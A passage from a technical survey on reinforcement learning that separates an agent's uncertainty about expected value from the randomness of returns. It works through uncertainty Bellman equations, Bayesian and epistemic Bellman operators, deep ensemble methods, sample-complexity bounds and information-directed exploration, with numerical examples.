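Dearden and colleagues tested both methods in a maze with 264 states, where the agent had to collect flags before reaching a goal. Over the first 20,000 steps, the agent that used the value of perfect information earned 818 with mixture updating and 403 with moment updating. Over the next 20,000 steps, it earned 1,100 and 660. But in a small chain of states, moment updating earned more at first and less later, and another exploration method, IEQL+, beat both. Each figure is an average of only ten runs.

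### The return as a value plus noise

Engel, Mannor and Meir (2005), in *Reinforcement learning with Gaussian processes*, wrote the return from a state as

G(s) = V(s) + ΔV(s),

where ΔV(s) is a random residual with a mean of zero. In a known environment, V(s) is a fixed number and all the randomness is in the residual. If the environment is unknown but rewards and transitions are deterministic, the residual is zero and all the uncertainty is about V(s).

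Substituting this into G = R + γG′ gives

R = V(s) − γV(s′) + N, where N = ΔV(s) − γΔV(s′).

Each reward is therefore a noisy measurement of the difference between one state's value and the discounted value of the next. Engel and colleagues combined these measurements with a Gaussian process, a prior under which similar states have correlated values, so an observation in one state also reduces uncertainty about states like it. This gives a posterior mean and variance for the value of every state, including states the agent has never visited.

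Successive measurements share a residual, so their noise is correlated. An earlier version of the method ignored this and was strictly correct only for deterministic transitions. The 2005 version includes the correlation but assumes that the residuals of different states are independent. In its basic form, it also assumes they all have the same variance, σ², which the user sets in advance. The value uncertainty depends on σ² and the states visited but not on the rewards received. If σ² is too low, the agent will therefore be overconfident, and surprising rewards will not correct this.

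### The uncertainty Bellman equation

The methods so far attach a belief directly to each value. An agent can also start from a posterior over environments and measure how much the value varies between environments drawn from it, as in the first section. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2018) covers undiscounted tasks that last H steps.

To avoid solving many sampled environments, O'Donoghue and colleagues derived a recursion for an upper bound, u, on the value uncertainty:

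u(s, a) = ν(s, a) + Σ π(a′ | s′) P̄(s′ | s, a) u(s′, a′).

Here P̄ is the posterior mean of the transition probabilities, the sum runs over next states and actions, and u is zero after the last step. The local term ν measures how little the agent knows about the present step:

ν(s, a) = Var(mean reward) + Q²max Σ Var(P(s′ | s, a)) / P̄(s′ | s, a).

The variances are over the posterior, and Qmax is the largest value that any state and action could have. The proof works backwards, showing that if u is at least as large as the true variance at one step, the recursion ensures the same is true at the step before.

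With a Dirichlet posterior, the sum in the local term simplifies to (K − 1)/(N + 1), where K is the number of possible next states and N is the total count, including the small constants from the prior. The local term therefore falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. It can still be far too large, because it multiplies the uncertainty about transitions by the square of the largest possible value. If all the possible next states had the same value, it would not matter which one followed, but the local term would be just as large.

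The recursion adds variances, whereas many exploration methods add a bonus at each step proportional to a standard deviation. O'Donoghue and colleagues show the difference with a choice between two actions. The first gives a single reward with variance σ² and ends the episode. The second leads through a chain of H states, each giving an independent reward with variance σ²/H. The agent knows the transitions but not the average rewards.

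After n tries of each action, the estimated average for the first action has a variance of σ²/n. Each state in the chain contributes σ²/(Hn), and the H contributions also add up to σ²/n. The agent is equally unsure of both actions, and the uncertainty Bellman equation gives that answer. Adding standard deviations along the chain gives

H × σ/√(Hn) = σ√(H/n),

which is √H times too large. With H = 10, the bonus for the chain is 3.2 times what it should be, and the agent would have to try the chain ten times as often as the first action before the bonuses were equal.

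In a simulation with H = 10, the first action had an expected reward of 1 and the chain had an expected reward of 0. An agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation quickly found the better action, while an agent using bonuses took much longer. The overstated bonus may not explain the whole difference, because the agents also chose actions differently. The uncertainty Bellman agent added random noise scaled by √u to each estimate, and the bonus agent added a bonus that grew slowly with time.

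The argument depends on the errors being independent. If the same mistake affected every estimate along the chain, the errors would add up in full, and it would be correct to add their standard deviations. This can happen when one neural network estimates all the rewards. O'Donoghue and colleagues nonetheless replaced the occasional random actions of DQN, an early deep Q-learning agent, with an approximation of their method, which improved performance in 51 of 57 Atari games.

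### An exact version

Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, found a local term that makes the recursion exact. The result follows from applying the law of total variance twice. Suppose the reward function is known. Let M be an environment drawn from the posterior, S′ the next state drawn from M, and X the value of S′ in M. Let U(s) be the value uncertainty of state s and V̄(s) the state's average value over the posterior.

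Splitting the variance of X by environment gives

Var(X) = U(s)/γ² + E[Var(X | M)],

because the value of s in M is a known reward plus γ times the mean of X in M. Splitting it by next state gives

Var(X) = Var(V̄(S′)) + E[U(S′)].

Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the exact uncertainty Bellman equation:

U(s) = γ² (Var(V̄(S′)) − E[Var(X | M)]) + γ² E[U(S′)].

The difference in the first brackets, the local term, is the total variance of the next state's average value, due to both chance and ignorance, minus the posterior average of the variance due to chance within each possible environment. Luis and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs about transitions from different states are independent and that no state occurs twice in an episode. The second split needs these assumptions because otherwise the identity of the next state could carry information about its value.

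They compared the exact recursion with an earlier upper bound, which was already tighter than that of O'Donoghue and colleagues, in a small process with two unknown probabilities:

| State | Local term, exact | Local term, earlier bound | Value uncertainty, exact | Value uncertainty, earlier bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | −0.6 | 5.0 | 15.7 | 21.3 |
| s₂ | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

The bound is about 36% too high at s₀, and the exact local term there is negative, which looks odd for part of a variance. An example without discounting reproduces the exact figures. From s₀, the agent reaches s₂ with a probability of either 0.6 or 0.7, and otherwise the episode ends with no reward. State s₂ has a value of either 40 or 50. All four combinations are equally likely, so the value of s₀ is 24, 28, 30 or 35, with a variance of 15.7.

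The recursion gives the same figure by adding two terms. The agent reaches s₂ with an average probability of 0.65, so the term from later states is 0.65 × 25, or 16.25. The local term is the total variance minus the average variance within the four possible environments. The total variance, calculated with the average value of 45, is 460.69. The average variance is 461.25, slightly more because the average of 40² and 50² is larger than 45². The local term is therefore −0.56, and the sum is 15.69. A negative local term corrects for an overestimate in the term from later states, and is possible because only the sum has to be a variance.

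Luis and colleagues call the ban on repeated states non-restrictive, since one can treat the same state at different times as different states. But a recursion that treats each visit as a new, independent unknown can make the agent far too confident, because the same mistaken belief affects every visit. Suppose an agent stays in one state forever and is unsure of the state's mean reward, with variance σ². The value is the mean reward divided by 1 − γ, so the value uncertainty is σ²/(1 − γ)², or 100σ² when γ is 0.9. The recursion gives σ²/(1 − γ²), or only 5.3σ².

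The assumptions usually fail in practice, and the negative local terms can then make the variance negative. Luis and colleagues replaced the negative terms with zero, which gives an upper bound that is still tighter than the earlier one. They tested the method in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent must go right at every step, with a small penalty each time, to find the only large reward. The method found the reward sooner than the alternatives at every grid size, and allowing slightly negative local terms improved its performance. It also had the lowest regret, the total shortfall from the best policy, in seven connected rooms where states do recur. Results with neural networks were more modest. In simulated robot control, an agent that averaged its ensemble's predictions and ignored their disagreement did nearly as well.

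An agent can use its uncertainty about expected value to act cautiously as well as to explore. In *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023), the same team added this uncertainty to an action's score when the agent could collect more data, and subtracted it when the agent had to learn from a fixed dataset. An agent with a fixed dataset cannot reduce its uncertainty, but subtracting it can help the agent avoid relying on values that the data barely support.

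In *EUBRL*, Ma and Lee (2025) replaced the estimated reward in the agent's planning with a weighted average of that estimate and the agent's uncertainty about the current step. The weight on uncertainty is proportional to the uncertainty, so the agent mostly looks for information at first and mostly pursues reward later. Because the weight shrinks along with the uncertainty, the exploration bonus falls in proportion to 1/N rather than 1/√N, where N is the number of visits. Ma and Lee proved that, over a long enough period in a finite environment, the regret is within logarithmic factors of the best that any method can guarantee.

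### Value distributions and return distributions

A variance does not show whether the agent's uncertainty is mostly about good or bad possibilities. Luis and colleagues therefore extended the approach to the whole posterior distribution of the value. Each sample from this posterior is the average return in one possible environment, whereas a sample from a return distribution is the total from a single run.

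The two distributions satisfy similar recursions. The ordinary Bellman equation for values holds exactly in each sampled environment, whereas the two sides of Bellemare's equation for returns are equal only in distribution. The recursion for values has the added complication that the transition probabilities and the next state's value may be correlated. Luis and colleagues again rule this out by assuming independent beliefs and no repeated states.

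Their algorithm learns quantiles with a technique borrowed from distributional reinforcement learning, so its output has the same form as a return-distribution method's, but the quantiles mean different things. A 5% quantile of −10 in the return distribution means that one run in twenty has a return below −10, whereas in the value distribution it means that the agent assigns a 5% probability to the average return being below −10.

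### What bootstrapped methods learn

The uncertainty Bellman equation starts from a posterior over environments, which is hard to maintain in large problems. Model-free methods instead learn values directly, usually by bootstrapping. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021) argued in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* that the uncertainty these methods produce is not uncertainty about values.

Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and always leads to the same next state, whose value the agent currently estimates as 10. With γ = 0.9, every try produces a training target of 9. If the agent treats these targets as independent measurements of the action's value, it soon assigns almost no uncertainty to the value of 9. But it has learned only where the action leads, and the estimate of 10 may still be badly wrong.

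Fellows and colleagues describe the data as informative about the Bellman operator, which turns a guess about later values into an updated value for the present. Bootstrapped methods infer a posterior over this operator, applied to the current guess. Fellows and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, the posterior settles on the true operator or the closest one the model can represent. A method that accounts for this can therefore reach the same solution as ordinary reinforcement learning. They also showed that existing methods ignore how the posterior shifts when the guess changes, so training may fail to converge.

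van der Vaart, Spaan and Yorke-Smith (2025), in *Epistemic Bellman Operators*, answered by defining an operator that acts on distributions over values. It draws a full set of later values from the current distribution, applies the ordinary Bellman operator, and adds random noise to represent the agent's uncertainty about the present step. In the example above, uncertainty about the guess of 10 would then carry over to the action. They proved that repeating this procedure on a fixed dataset always leads to the same final distribution. For a fixed policy, its mean is the ordinary solution of the Bellman equation.

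This shows that the procedure has a definite result, but not that the result is the correct posterior. The operator draws new noise at every step, independently of the later values, so with one recurring state its final variance is σ²/(1 − γ²), the same underestimate as before. The operator makes bootstrapped uncertainty coherent, but it could still leave an agent too confident in environments where states recur.

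van der Vaart and colleagues also used the operator to find a fault in a popular form of exploration, in which the agent draws one set of values from its posterior and takes the action that looks best. When the agent uses the same draw to choose the next action and to estimate its value, it favours actions that the draw happens to overrate. In a small test environment, the overestimate grew in proportion to the noise. Choosing with one draw and evaluating with another removed it.

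### Deep epistemic value functions

Neural networks also make it hard to represent ignorance. Networks in an ensemble may make similar predictions for situations that none of them was trained on. A common remedy is to add a different fixed random function, called a prior, to each network's output. Training teaches each network to cancel its prior where there is data, but the priors remain elsewhere and make the predictions differ.

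Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, showed that this remedy causes trouble with bootstrapping. Write each prediction as f + g, where f is the trainable network and g is the prior. The temporal-difference error is then

r + γ(f + g)(s′) − (f + g)(s) = [r + γg(s′) − g(s)] + γf(s′) − f(s).

The trainable network therefore learns as if the reward were the expression in square brackets. If the true reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the prior is 2 in the present state and −1 in the next, the apparent reward is −2.9. The prior is unrelated to the task, so it acts as noise in the reward, and bootstrapping spreads this noise to earlier states. This would do no lasting harm in a table with one entry per state, because the correct f is the true value minus g, and adding g back gives the true value. But a neural network only approximates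 f, and a rough function is harder to approximate.

The DEVOTE algorithm uses three networks. A base network learns the expected return from the rewards alone. A corrector learns to cancel the prior in states the agent has visited, so whatever remains of the prior marks unfamiliar states. The third network learns the discounted sum of these remainders along the agent's future path. Each network has its own loss, so an error in one cannot mask an error in another. On a simulated task of swinging up a pole, this separation gave more accurate values, and uncertainty estimates that better identified unfamiliar states and more closely matched the actual errors.

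DEVOTE also uses random priors that vary more between data points, so that predictions differ in gaps where they can agree under standard priors. It periodically moves the exploration networks' weights slightly towards new random values, because networks trained on a constantly changing target gradually lose the ability to learn.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues first tested DEVOTE without any task reward, measuring how much of each environment the agent reached. DEVOTE covered more than all four alternatives in a spiral maze and in a simulated running robot environment, and it matched the best of them in DeepSea. These alternatives included an ensemble with random priors and a method that learned a model of the environment. When rewards were added, DEVOTE earned the most in two harder tasks: guiding a four-legged robot around a wall and moving an object to an unknown target. Each result is an average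 of five runs. Removing the separate losses reduced coverage in all three reward-free environments, while the periodic resets mattered most in the maze.

The final algorithm does not estimate value uncertainty in the strict sense. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that exploration improved when the third network added up the absolute sizes of the remainders. This is close to adding standard deviations, which overstated the uncertainty in the chain example. They do not guarantee that the estimates are calibrated. The corrector also learns the same noise-free target on every visit, however variable the rewards are. An agent needs more visits to learn the average in a noisy state than in a less noisy one, but DEVOTE's uncertainty estimate can disappear equally fast in both.

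## How the two recursions differ, worked through on one example

The return-variance Bellman equation and the exact uncertainty Bellman equation have the same structure. Suppose the reward is known and depends only on the state, and let P(s′ | s) be the probability of moving from s to s′ under the agent's policy. The return variance in a known environment satisfies

σ²(s) = γ² Var(V(S′)) + γ² Σ P(s′ | s) σ²(s′),

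and the value uncertainty satisfies

U(s) = γ² u(s) + γ² Σ P̄(s′ | s) U(s′).

Both equations average the variances at the next states and multiply the result by γ². They differ in the local term and in the transition probabilities, which are the true P for the return variance and the posterior mean P̄ for the value uncertainty.

The mean probabilities P̄ combine randomness in the environment with the agent's uncertainty about the environment. Luis and colleagues point out that P̄ can be random even if every environment the agent considers possible is deterministic. For example, the sealed machine from the first section either always pays or never pays, but P̄ gives each outcome a probability of 1/2.

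An agent that doesn't know P might put P̄ into the return-variance equation instead. If its beliefs about different states are independent and no state occurs twice in a run, the result is the total predictive variance. Each step of a run then depends on a transition the agent has not yet seen in that run, so the possible runs have the same probabilities as in an environment where P̄ is the truth. The average return variance has a recursion of its own under the same assumptions. All three recursions use P̄ to average over next states, and their local terms add up:

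| Variance | Local term, before multiplying by γ² |
|---|---|
| Total predictive variance | Variance of the next state's average value, with the next state drawn from P̄ |
| Average return variance | Variance of the next state's value within each possible environment, averaged over the posterior |
| Value uncertainty | The total's local term minus the average return variance's local term |

The subtraction in the last row is the u(s) of the exact uncertainty Bellman equation.

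These relations can fail when states recur. In Sobel's gamble, the agent returns to the same state after every failure. After one success in five attempts, the agent's posterior mean for the success probability is 2/7. Solving the Bellman equation with that probability gives a value of 4.4, but averaging the value over the posterior gives 4.2.

### Splitting the variance of one transition

A Dirichlet posterior gives a simple formula for how much of the variance of one transition is due to chance and how much to ignorance. Suppose a state has K possible next states with known values v₁, …, v_K. Let n be the total count behind the posterior, including the small constants from the prior, and let m_k be the mean probability of next state k. The variance of the next state's value under the mean probabilities is

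T = Σ m_k v_k² − (Σ m_k v_k)².

The average value of the next state is Σ P_k v_k, and the agent is unsure of it because it is unsure of the probabilities P_k. Mannor and colleagues list the variances and covariances of a Dirichlet distribution:

Var(P_k) = m_k(1 − m_k)/(n + 1),

Cov(P_j, P_k) = −m_j m_k/(n + 1).

Multiplying each by the corresponding values and adding over all pairs of next states gives

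Var(Σ P_k v_k) = T/(n + 1).

This is the epistemic part. By the law of total variance, the rest of T is the average variance due to chance, or the aleatoric part:

T − T/(n + 1) = T × n/(n + 1).

Both parts are multiples of T, so doubling the differences between the next states' values quadruples both. Each part's share of the total depends only on n. Chance accounts for two thirds of the total when n is 2, 91% when n is 10 and 99.9% when n is 1,000. As n grows, only the epistemic part is sure to shrink toward zero.

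O'Donoghue and colleagues used a local term in their upper bound with the same divisor, n + 1, but with Q²max × (K − 1) in place of T. If all values lie between 0 and Qmax, T is at most a quarter of Q²max, so their term is at least four times too large even with only two possible next states.

### Ten or nothing

From state s₁, an agent moves to a state worth 10 with probability p and otherwise to a state worth 0. The agent receives no reward in s₁, and the discount factor is 0.9, so the return from s₁ is either 9 or 0. For a given p, the value of s₁ is 9p and the return variance is 81p(1 − p).

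With two possible next states, the Dirichlet distribution becomes a Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) corresponds to counts of a wins and b losses, so n = a + b. The mean of p is 1/2 in every row of the table below, so the expected return is 4.5, T is 25, and the total predictive variance is 0.81 × 25 = 20.25.

| Belief about p | n | Average return variance | Value uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
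| Beta(500, 500) | 1,000 | 20.23 | 0.02 | 20.25 |
| Beta(5, 5) | 10 | 18.41 | 1.84 | 20.25 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 13.50 | 6.75 | 20.25 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | Near 0 | 0 | 20.25 | 20.25 |

With Beta(500, 500), the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the value of s₁ is 0.14. With Beta(1, 1), which treats every p as equally likely, it is 2.6. In the last row, the value is either 0 or 9, and the standard deviation is 4.5. A Beta distribution with two equal counts approaches this belief as the counts shrink to zero, because almost all the probability then lies near p = 0 or p = 1.

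Now suppose the agent starts one step earlier, in a state s₀ that always leads to s₁ and gives no reward. Both local terms are zero, because there is only one possible next state. Each variance is 0.81 times its value at s₁, so the proportions stay the same.

The recursions behave differently if a chance event comes first. Suppose a flip of a coin known to be fair determines whether the agent moves from s₀ to s₁ or the run ends with no reward. The table compares the three starting points under Beta(1, 1).

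| Starting point | Average return variance | Value uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 13.500 | 6.750 | 20.250 |
| s₀, with a certain step to s₁ | 10.935 | 5.468 | 16.403 |
| s₀, with a fair coin toss | 10.935 | 1.367 | 12.302 |

The coin toss halves the contribution of s₁ to the value of s₀, so it divides the value uncertainty by four. But averaging the uncertainty over next states only halves it, giving 0.81 × 1/2 × 6.75, or 2.73. The local term corrects for this. It is the variance of the next state's average value (4.5 or 0) minus the average variance due to chance within each possible environment. That is 5.06 − 6.75 = −1.69, or −1.37 after discounting. Adding this to 2.73 gives the correct value uncertainty of about 1.37.

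The return variance needs no such correction. Half of all runs reach s₁ and include all of its randomness, while the other half include none, so averaging the variance over next states gives the right contribution from later steps. That contribution is 0.81 × 1/2 × 13.5, or 5.47. The coin toss itself adds 0.81 × 6.75, which is also 5.47. The sum equals the figure for the certain step only because of the numbers chosen for this example.

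### Why noisy returns are slower to learn from

Value uncertainty takes more runs to reduce when the return variance is high. The simplest way to estimate a value is the Monte Carlo method, which averages the returns from independent runs. The variance of this estimate is the return variance divided by the number of runs. If p is 1/2 in the ten-or-nothing example, 100 runs give a standard error of 0.45, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 2,025 runs. If p is 1, every run returns 9 and the estimate has no error.

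The Dirichlet formula has the same form, since T/(n + 1) equals T × n/(n + 1) divided by n. So for each row in the first ten-or-nothing table that has a Beta belief, the value uncertainty is the average return variance divided by n. For Beta(1, 1), n is 2 and the average return variance is 13.5, so the value uncertainty is 6.75.

The relation is less direct when a run passes through many states. For a known reward, the second-order approximation by Mannor and colleagues reduces to

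parametric variance ≈ Σ d(x)² γ² Var(V(S′) | x) / N(x),

where the sum is over states x, N(x) is the number of transitions observed from x, and d(x) is the expected number of visits to x, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. Expanding Sobel's recursion gives

σ²(s) = Σ d₂(x) γ² Var(V(S′) | x),

where d₂(x) is the same count of visits but discounted by γ²ᵗ. Both formulas add up the same one-step variances with different weights. For the return variance, each visit to a state brings a new random outcome, so the variances add. The parametric variance squares the number of visits because an error in the estimated transition probabilities affects every visit in the same way.

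In Sobel's gamble, the discounted one-step variance is 11.11, d is 1.67 and d₂ is 1.25, so the return variance is 13.89, as before, and the parametric variance after N gambles is about 30.9/N. After 5,000 gambles with 1,000 successes, the standard deviation of the estimated value is about 0.08, which matches the experienced agent's posterior in the previous section. Those gambles make up 1,000 complete runs, and a Monte Carlo estimate from them would have a standard error of 0.12. The model-based estimate is more precise because it uses every gamble to estimate the same success probability.

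### Temporal-difference estimates

Temporal-difference learning bootstraps from earlier estimates, so the variance of each new estimate depends on the variance of the earlier ones. Pan and Schölkopf (2026), in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction*, extended Sobel's recursion to this case. They studied learning in phases. In each phase, the agent collects n new trajectories of k steps from every state and updates all the values at once. A state's new value is the average, over its n trajectories, of the sum of discounted rewards plus γᵏ times the previous estimate for the trajectory's final state.

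They first showed that the variance of a Monte Carlo estimate satisfies a version of Sobel's recursion with k-step segments and n samples. They then proved a similar inequality for temporal-difference estimates:

variance of the new estimate ≤ local term + γ²ᵏ × average variance of the previous estimates.

The local term is the variance of the averaged k-step target when the previous estimates are replaced by their expected values. After many phases, the variance of the current estimate is at most that of a Monte Carlo estimate from n full runs. It doesn't usually fall to zero, because each phase uses only n new trajectories per state.

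The inequality becomes an equality when the previous estimates at the ends of the trajectories are perfectly correlated, for example when all the trajectories end in the same state. If the trajectories end in different states, the errors in those estimates partly cancel. Each new estimate then uses data from a larger pool of past trajectories, which is one reason bootstrapping reduces variance.

Pan and Schölkopf tested this on a loop of eight states in which a random action gives a reward of +1/4 or −1/4. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return variance is 3.14, so a Monte Carlo estimate from eight runs has a variance of 0.39. When the agent always moved to the next state, temporal-difference learning had about the same error as Monte Carlo for every k they tried. They then made the agent stay in place a quarter of the time. This left the return variance unchanged, because all the states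 have the same value, but it reduced the temporal-difference error. An agent can therefore learn values more precisely in one environment than in another with the same return variance.

Some return variance need not slow learning. In the loop, all the variance comes from the agent's own random choice of actions, which the agent observes. Direct Advantage Estimation, which estimates how much each action changes the expected return and subtracts this effect, removed almost all the resulting error. It could not remove the error from rewards that the environment randomly withheld. The theory covers synchronized updates and independently sampled transitions. Pan and Schölkopf say it is unclear how far the theory extends to an agent learning from one continuous stream of experience.

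### Return variance in proofs about sample size

Theorists also use the return-variance recursion to help prove how much data is enough. Suppose an agent has a simulator that can generate a next state from any state and action. It draws n next states for each state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from the frequencies, and solves the Bellman equation with those estimates. If every reward is between 0 and 1, no value can exceed H = 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. The question is how large n must be for the estimated values to be within ε of the true values with high probability.

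For a fixed policy, the error in an estimated value is a sum of one-step errors along the agent's future path, with each state weighted by its discounted number of visits. These weights add up to H. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of possible values, bounds each one-step error by roughly H/√n. The total error is then at most about H²/√n, so n must grow in proportion to H⁴/ε² for this bound to reach ε.

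*On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Azar, Munos and Kappen, 2012) reduced H⁴ to H³ using Bernstein's inequality, which bounds each one-step error by roughly the standard deviation of the next state's value divided by √n. This standard deviation can be as large as H/2 in a single state, so bounding each state separately would still give H⁴. But it can't be that large at every step. By Sobel's recursion, the discounted one-step variances add up to the return variance, which is at most H²/4 because the return lies between 0 and H.

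By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weighted sum of the standard deviations is at most the square root of the product of the total weight and the weighted sum of the variances. Ignoring constants, this bound is √(H × H²) = H^1.5. The total error is therefore about H^1.5/√n, and n needs to grow only in proportion to H³/ε². With γ = 0.99, H is 100, so the required n falls by a factor of about 100, before constants.

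*Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process (2018)* describes the variance recursion as the crucial observation behind its own near-optimal bound. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets (2026)* gives a bound half as large on the weighted sum of the standard deviations:

√(1 + γ) / (2γ(1 − γ)^1.5).

With γ = 0.99 this is about 712, compared with 5,000 if one bounds each state separately. The number of samples grows with the square of the error bound, so the smaller bound reduces it by a factor of about 49 once these constants are included.

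Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, used Sobel's result for an agent that has no simulator and must explore. They bounded the number of time steps at which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one, and they too reduced H⁴ to H³. Their proof assumes that each action has at most two possible next states. Without that assumption, their bound grows by a factor of roughly the number of states.

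A state that the agent rarely leaves shows why Bernstein's inequality requires fewer visits than Hoeffding's. If the agent stays there with probability p, where p is greater than γ, an error in the estimate of p changes the value by about H² times that error. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't take the size of p into account and requires about H⁴/ε² visits. Bernstein's inequality multiplies this number by p(1 − p), which is less than 1/H, so H³/ε² visits are enough.

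The recursion applies only when the values and the transition probabilities belong to the same environment. Errors in an estimated model naturally lead to a mixed expression, with visits counted in the true environment and values taken from the estimated one. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, bounded this mixed expression directly, where earlier proofs had needed several intermediate steps. They showed that, for S states and A actions,

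S × A × H³ × log(SA/δ) / ε²

samples in total are enough, up to a constant factor, to find a policy within ε of the best with probability 1 − δ. They also proved that no method can need fewer, again up to a constant, if it fixes the number of samples for each state and action in advance. Azar and colleagues had given a lower bound with the same H³, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof in the team's 2013 paper.

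These results describe how the amount of data must grow in the worst case, and their constants can be very large. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, Zurek and Chen's guarantee requires about 12 billion samples per state-action pair for 95% confidence.

A variance recursion can also help in proofs where the exact uncertainty Bellman equation, which assumes independent beliefs, does not apply. In posterior sampling, the agent draws one environment from its posterior before each episode and follows the best policy for that environment. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this method's worst-case regret grows as slowly as possible with the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof applies a Bellman-based variance argument to the difference between values in the sampled and true environments. It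 holds for any prior, including one in which learning about one state changes the agent's beliefs about every other state.

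## The case for estimating both at once

In Sobel's example, the agent that has gambled only five times has an average return variance of 12.6 and a value uncertainty of 3.5, while the agent that has gambled 5,000 times has 13.9 and 0.006. An agent that knows both figures can look for experience or advice where its value uncertainty is high, and a cautious one can also avoid actions whose return variance is high. An agent that knows only the total could not distinguish the fair coin from the sealed machine in the first section.

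Kanazawa, Wang and Gupta (2022), in *Distributional Actor-Critic Ensemble for Uncertainty-Aware Continuous Control*, argue that the right response to value uncertainty also changes between training and deployment. During training, an agent should seek out situations it knows little about. After deployment, unexpectedly high value uncertainty should trigger a warning, because the agent's next action may be poor or harmful, and the user may need to collect new data and retrain the agent. They use the return distribution separately, to learn a policy that avoids known risks.

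An agent that is indifferent to risk may also need both estimates, to tell how much it would learn from one more return. Suppose its belief about an action's average return is normal with variance σ², and each return is normal with variance ρ². After one more return, the variance of its belief is

σ²ρ² / (σ² + ρ²).

If σ² is 4, a single return reduces the value uncertainty to 0.8 when ρ² is 1, but only to 3.6 when ρ² is 36.

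### Sampling whole environments

In small problems, an agent can estimate both variances by sampling environments from its posterior, as Valdettaro and Faisal do. In each sampled environment, they solve the ordinary Bellman equation for the values and Sobel's recursion for the return variances. The variance of the values across samples estimates the value uncertainty, and the mean of the return variances estimates the average return variance.

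This method includes uncertainty about every later step in its estimate of value uncertainty, because each sampled environment stays the same throughout a run. For the agent with five gambles, it gives the correct value uncertainty of 3.5. A recursion that treated each visit as a new unknown would give only 1.8.

The computation needed to solve the equations grows with the cube of the number of states. Simulating runs in each sampled environment is an alternative, but with a discount factor of 0.999 and rewards of up to 1, guaranteeing an error below 0.001 takes runs of nearly 14,000 steps. Valdettaro and Faisal therefore prefer exact solutions for problems with fewer than about 1,000 states. In a small grid with a cliff, their estimates of value uncertainty became small as the dataset grew, and their estimates of return variance were higher when the environment was more likely to push the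 agent towards the edge.

They also applied the method to intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, grouped into 752 states and 25 treatments. Recovery gave a reward of 1 and death gave 0, so the return was close to either 1 or 0. The variance of such a return depends almost entirely on the probability of survival, so estimating the variance separately adds little to an estimate of the value.

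The choice of prior mattered more. Even after Valdettaro and Faisal fitted the prior to the data, the posterior gave substantial probability to next states that no patient had reached. A treatment that had been tried a few times and always failed could then look better than one that had been tried many times and rarely succeeded. They switched to a prior that allowed only death and the next states observed in the data. Even an exact calculation depends on what the agent assumes about transitions it has never seen.

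### Local and propagated ignorance

Larger problems usually require neural networks, which make it harder to pass uncertainty about expected value from later steps back to earlier ones. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) distinguishes local uncertainty about a single prediction from global uncertainty, which includes what may happen later.

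The network represents local uncertainty with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. Each pattern of active units gives a different prediction, and the spread of these predictions is used to measure that uncertainty. For each action, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution of returns. To choose an action, the agent samples one dropout pattern, then one return for each action, and takes the action with the highest sampled return.

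This rule favours actions with variable returns. Moerland and colleagues defend it only for deterministic environments, where all the variation comes from the agent's own choices. If an action sometimes leads to a high return, the agent can learn to make the later choices that produce it. In a random environment, the same rule could make the agent keep choosing actions whose high returns come from luck, so they recommend using the expected return there.

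The network's standard deviation does not match the return variance even in a deterministic environment. Moerland and colleagues train it towards

σ(s, a) = γσ(s′, a′),

which leaves out the local term in Sobel's recursion. Suppose the agent's next choice is equally likely to lead to a certain return of 0 or a certain return of 10. Without discounting, the return has a standard deviation of 5, but both later standard deviations are zero, so the training target is also zero. With a discount factor below 1, the only exact solution is zero in every state. The spread that remains during training may instead reflect how far learning has progressed along the paths ahead, which could still be useful for exploration.

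Moerland and colleagues tested the combined method on a chain of states with two actions in each, where the agent received a reward only if it chose the correct action every time. An agent that acted randomly 5% of the time learned nothing, even on the shortest chain. The combined method did best, but it also struggled with a chain of 100 states. On standard control tasks, the methods' results were much closer. Clements and colleagues point out that the combined method gives only the total uncertainty, because it passes ignorance back together with the return distribution. An agent could not use it to seek ignorance while avoiding risk.

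### Dividing ignorance by noise

*Information-Directed Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps the two estimates separate and uses both to choose what to try. An ensemble of networks gives each action a mean value μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which represents disagreement about that value. A separate distributional network estimates the return variance ρ(a)². The agent then calculates a pessimistic estimate of what it might lose by taking an action:

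Δ(a) = max over a′ of [μ(a′) + λσ(a′)] − [μ(a) − λσ(a)],

where λ sets the width of the confidence intervals. It compares this possible loss with the information it expects to gain,

I(a) = log(1 + σ(a)²/ρ(a)²),

and takes the action with the lowest Δ(a)²/I(a).

Suppose λ is 1 and two actions both have a σ of 1. Action A has a mean of 5 and a ρ of 3, while action B has a mean of 4.5 and a ρ of 1. The possible losses are 2 for A and 2.5 for B, and the information gains are 0.105 and 0.693. The ratios are about 38 for A and 9 for B, so the agent tries B. A rule that added only σ to the mean would choose A, even though the agent would learn much less from trying A once than from trying B once.

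On Atari games, this approach outperformed methods that modelled only one of the two uncertainties. However, Clements and colleagues object that the variance of a learned return distribution also reflects the agent's ignorance when it has little relevant data. This would make ρ² too high and the estimated information gain too low, so the agent could explore unfamiliar actions too little.

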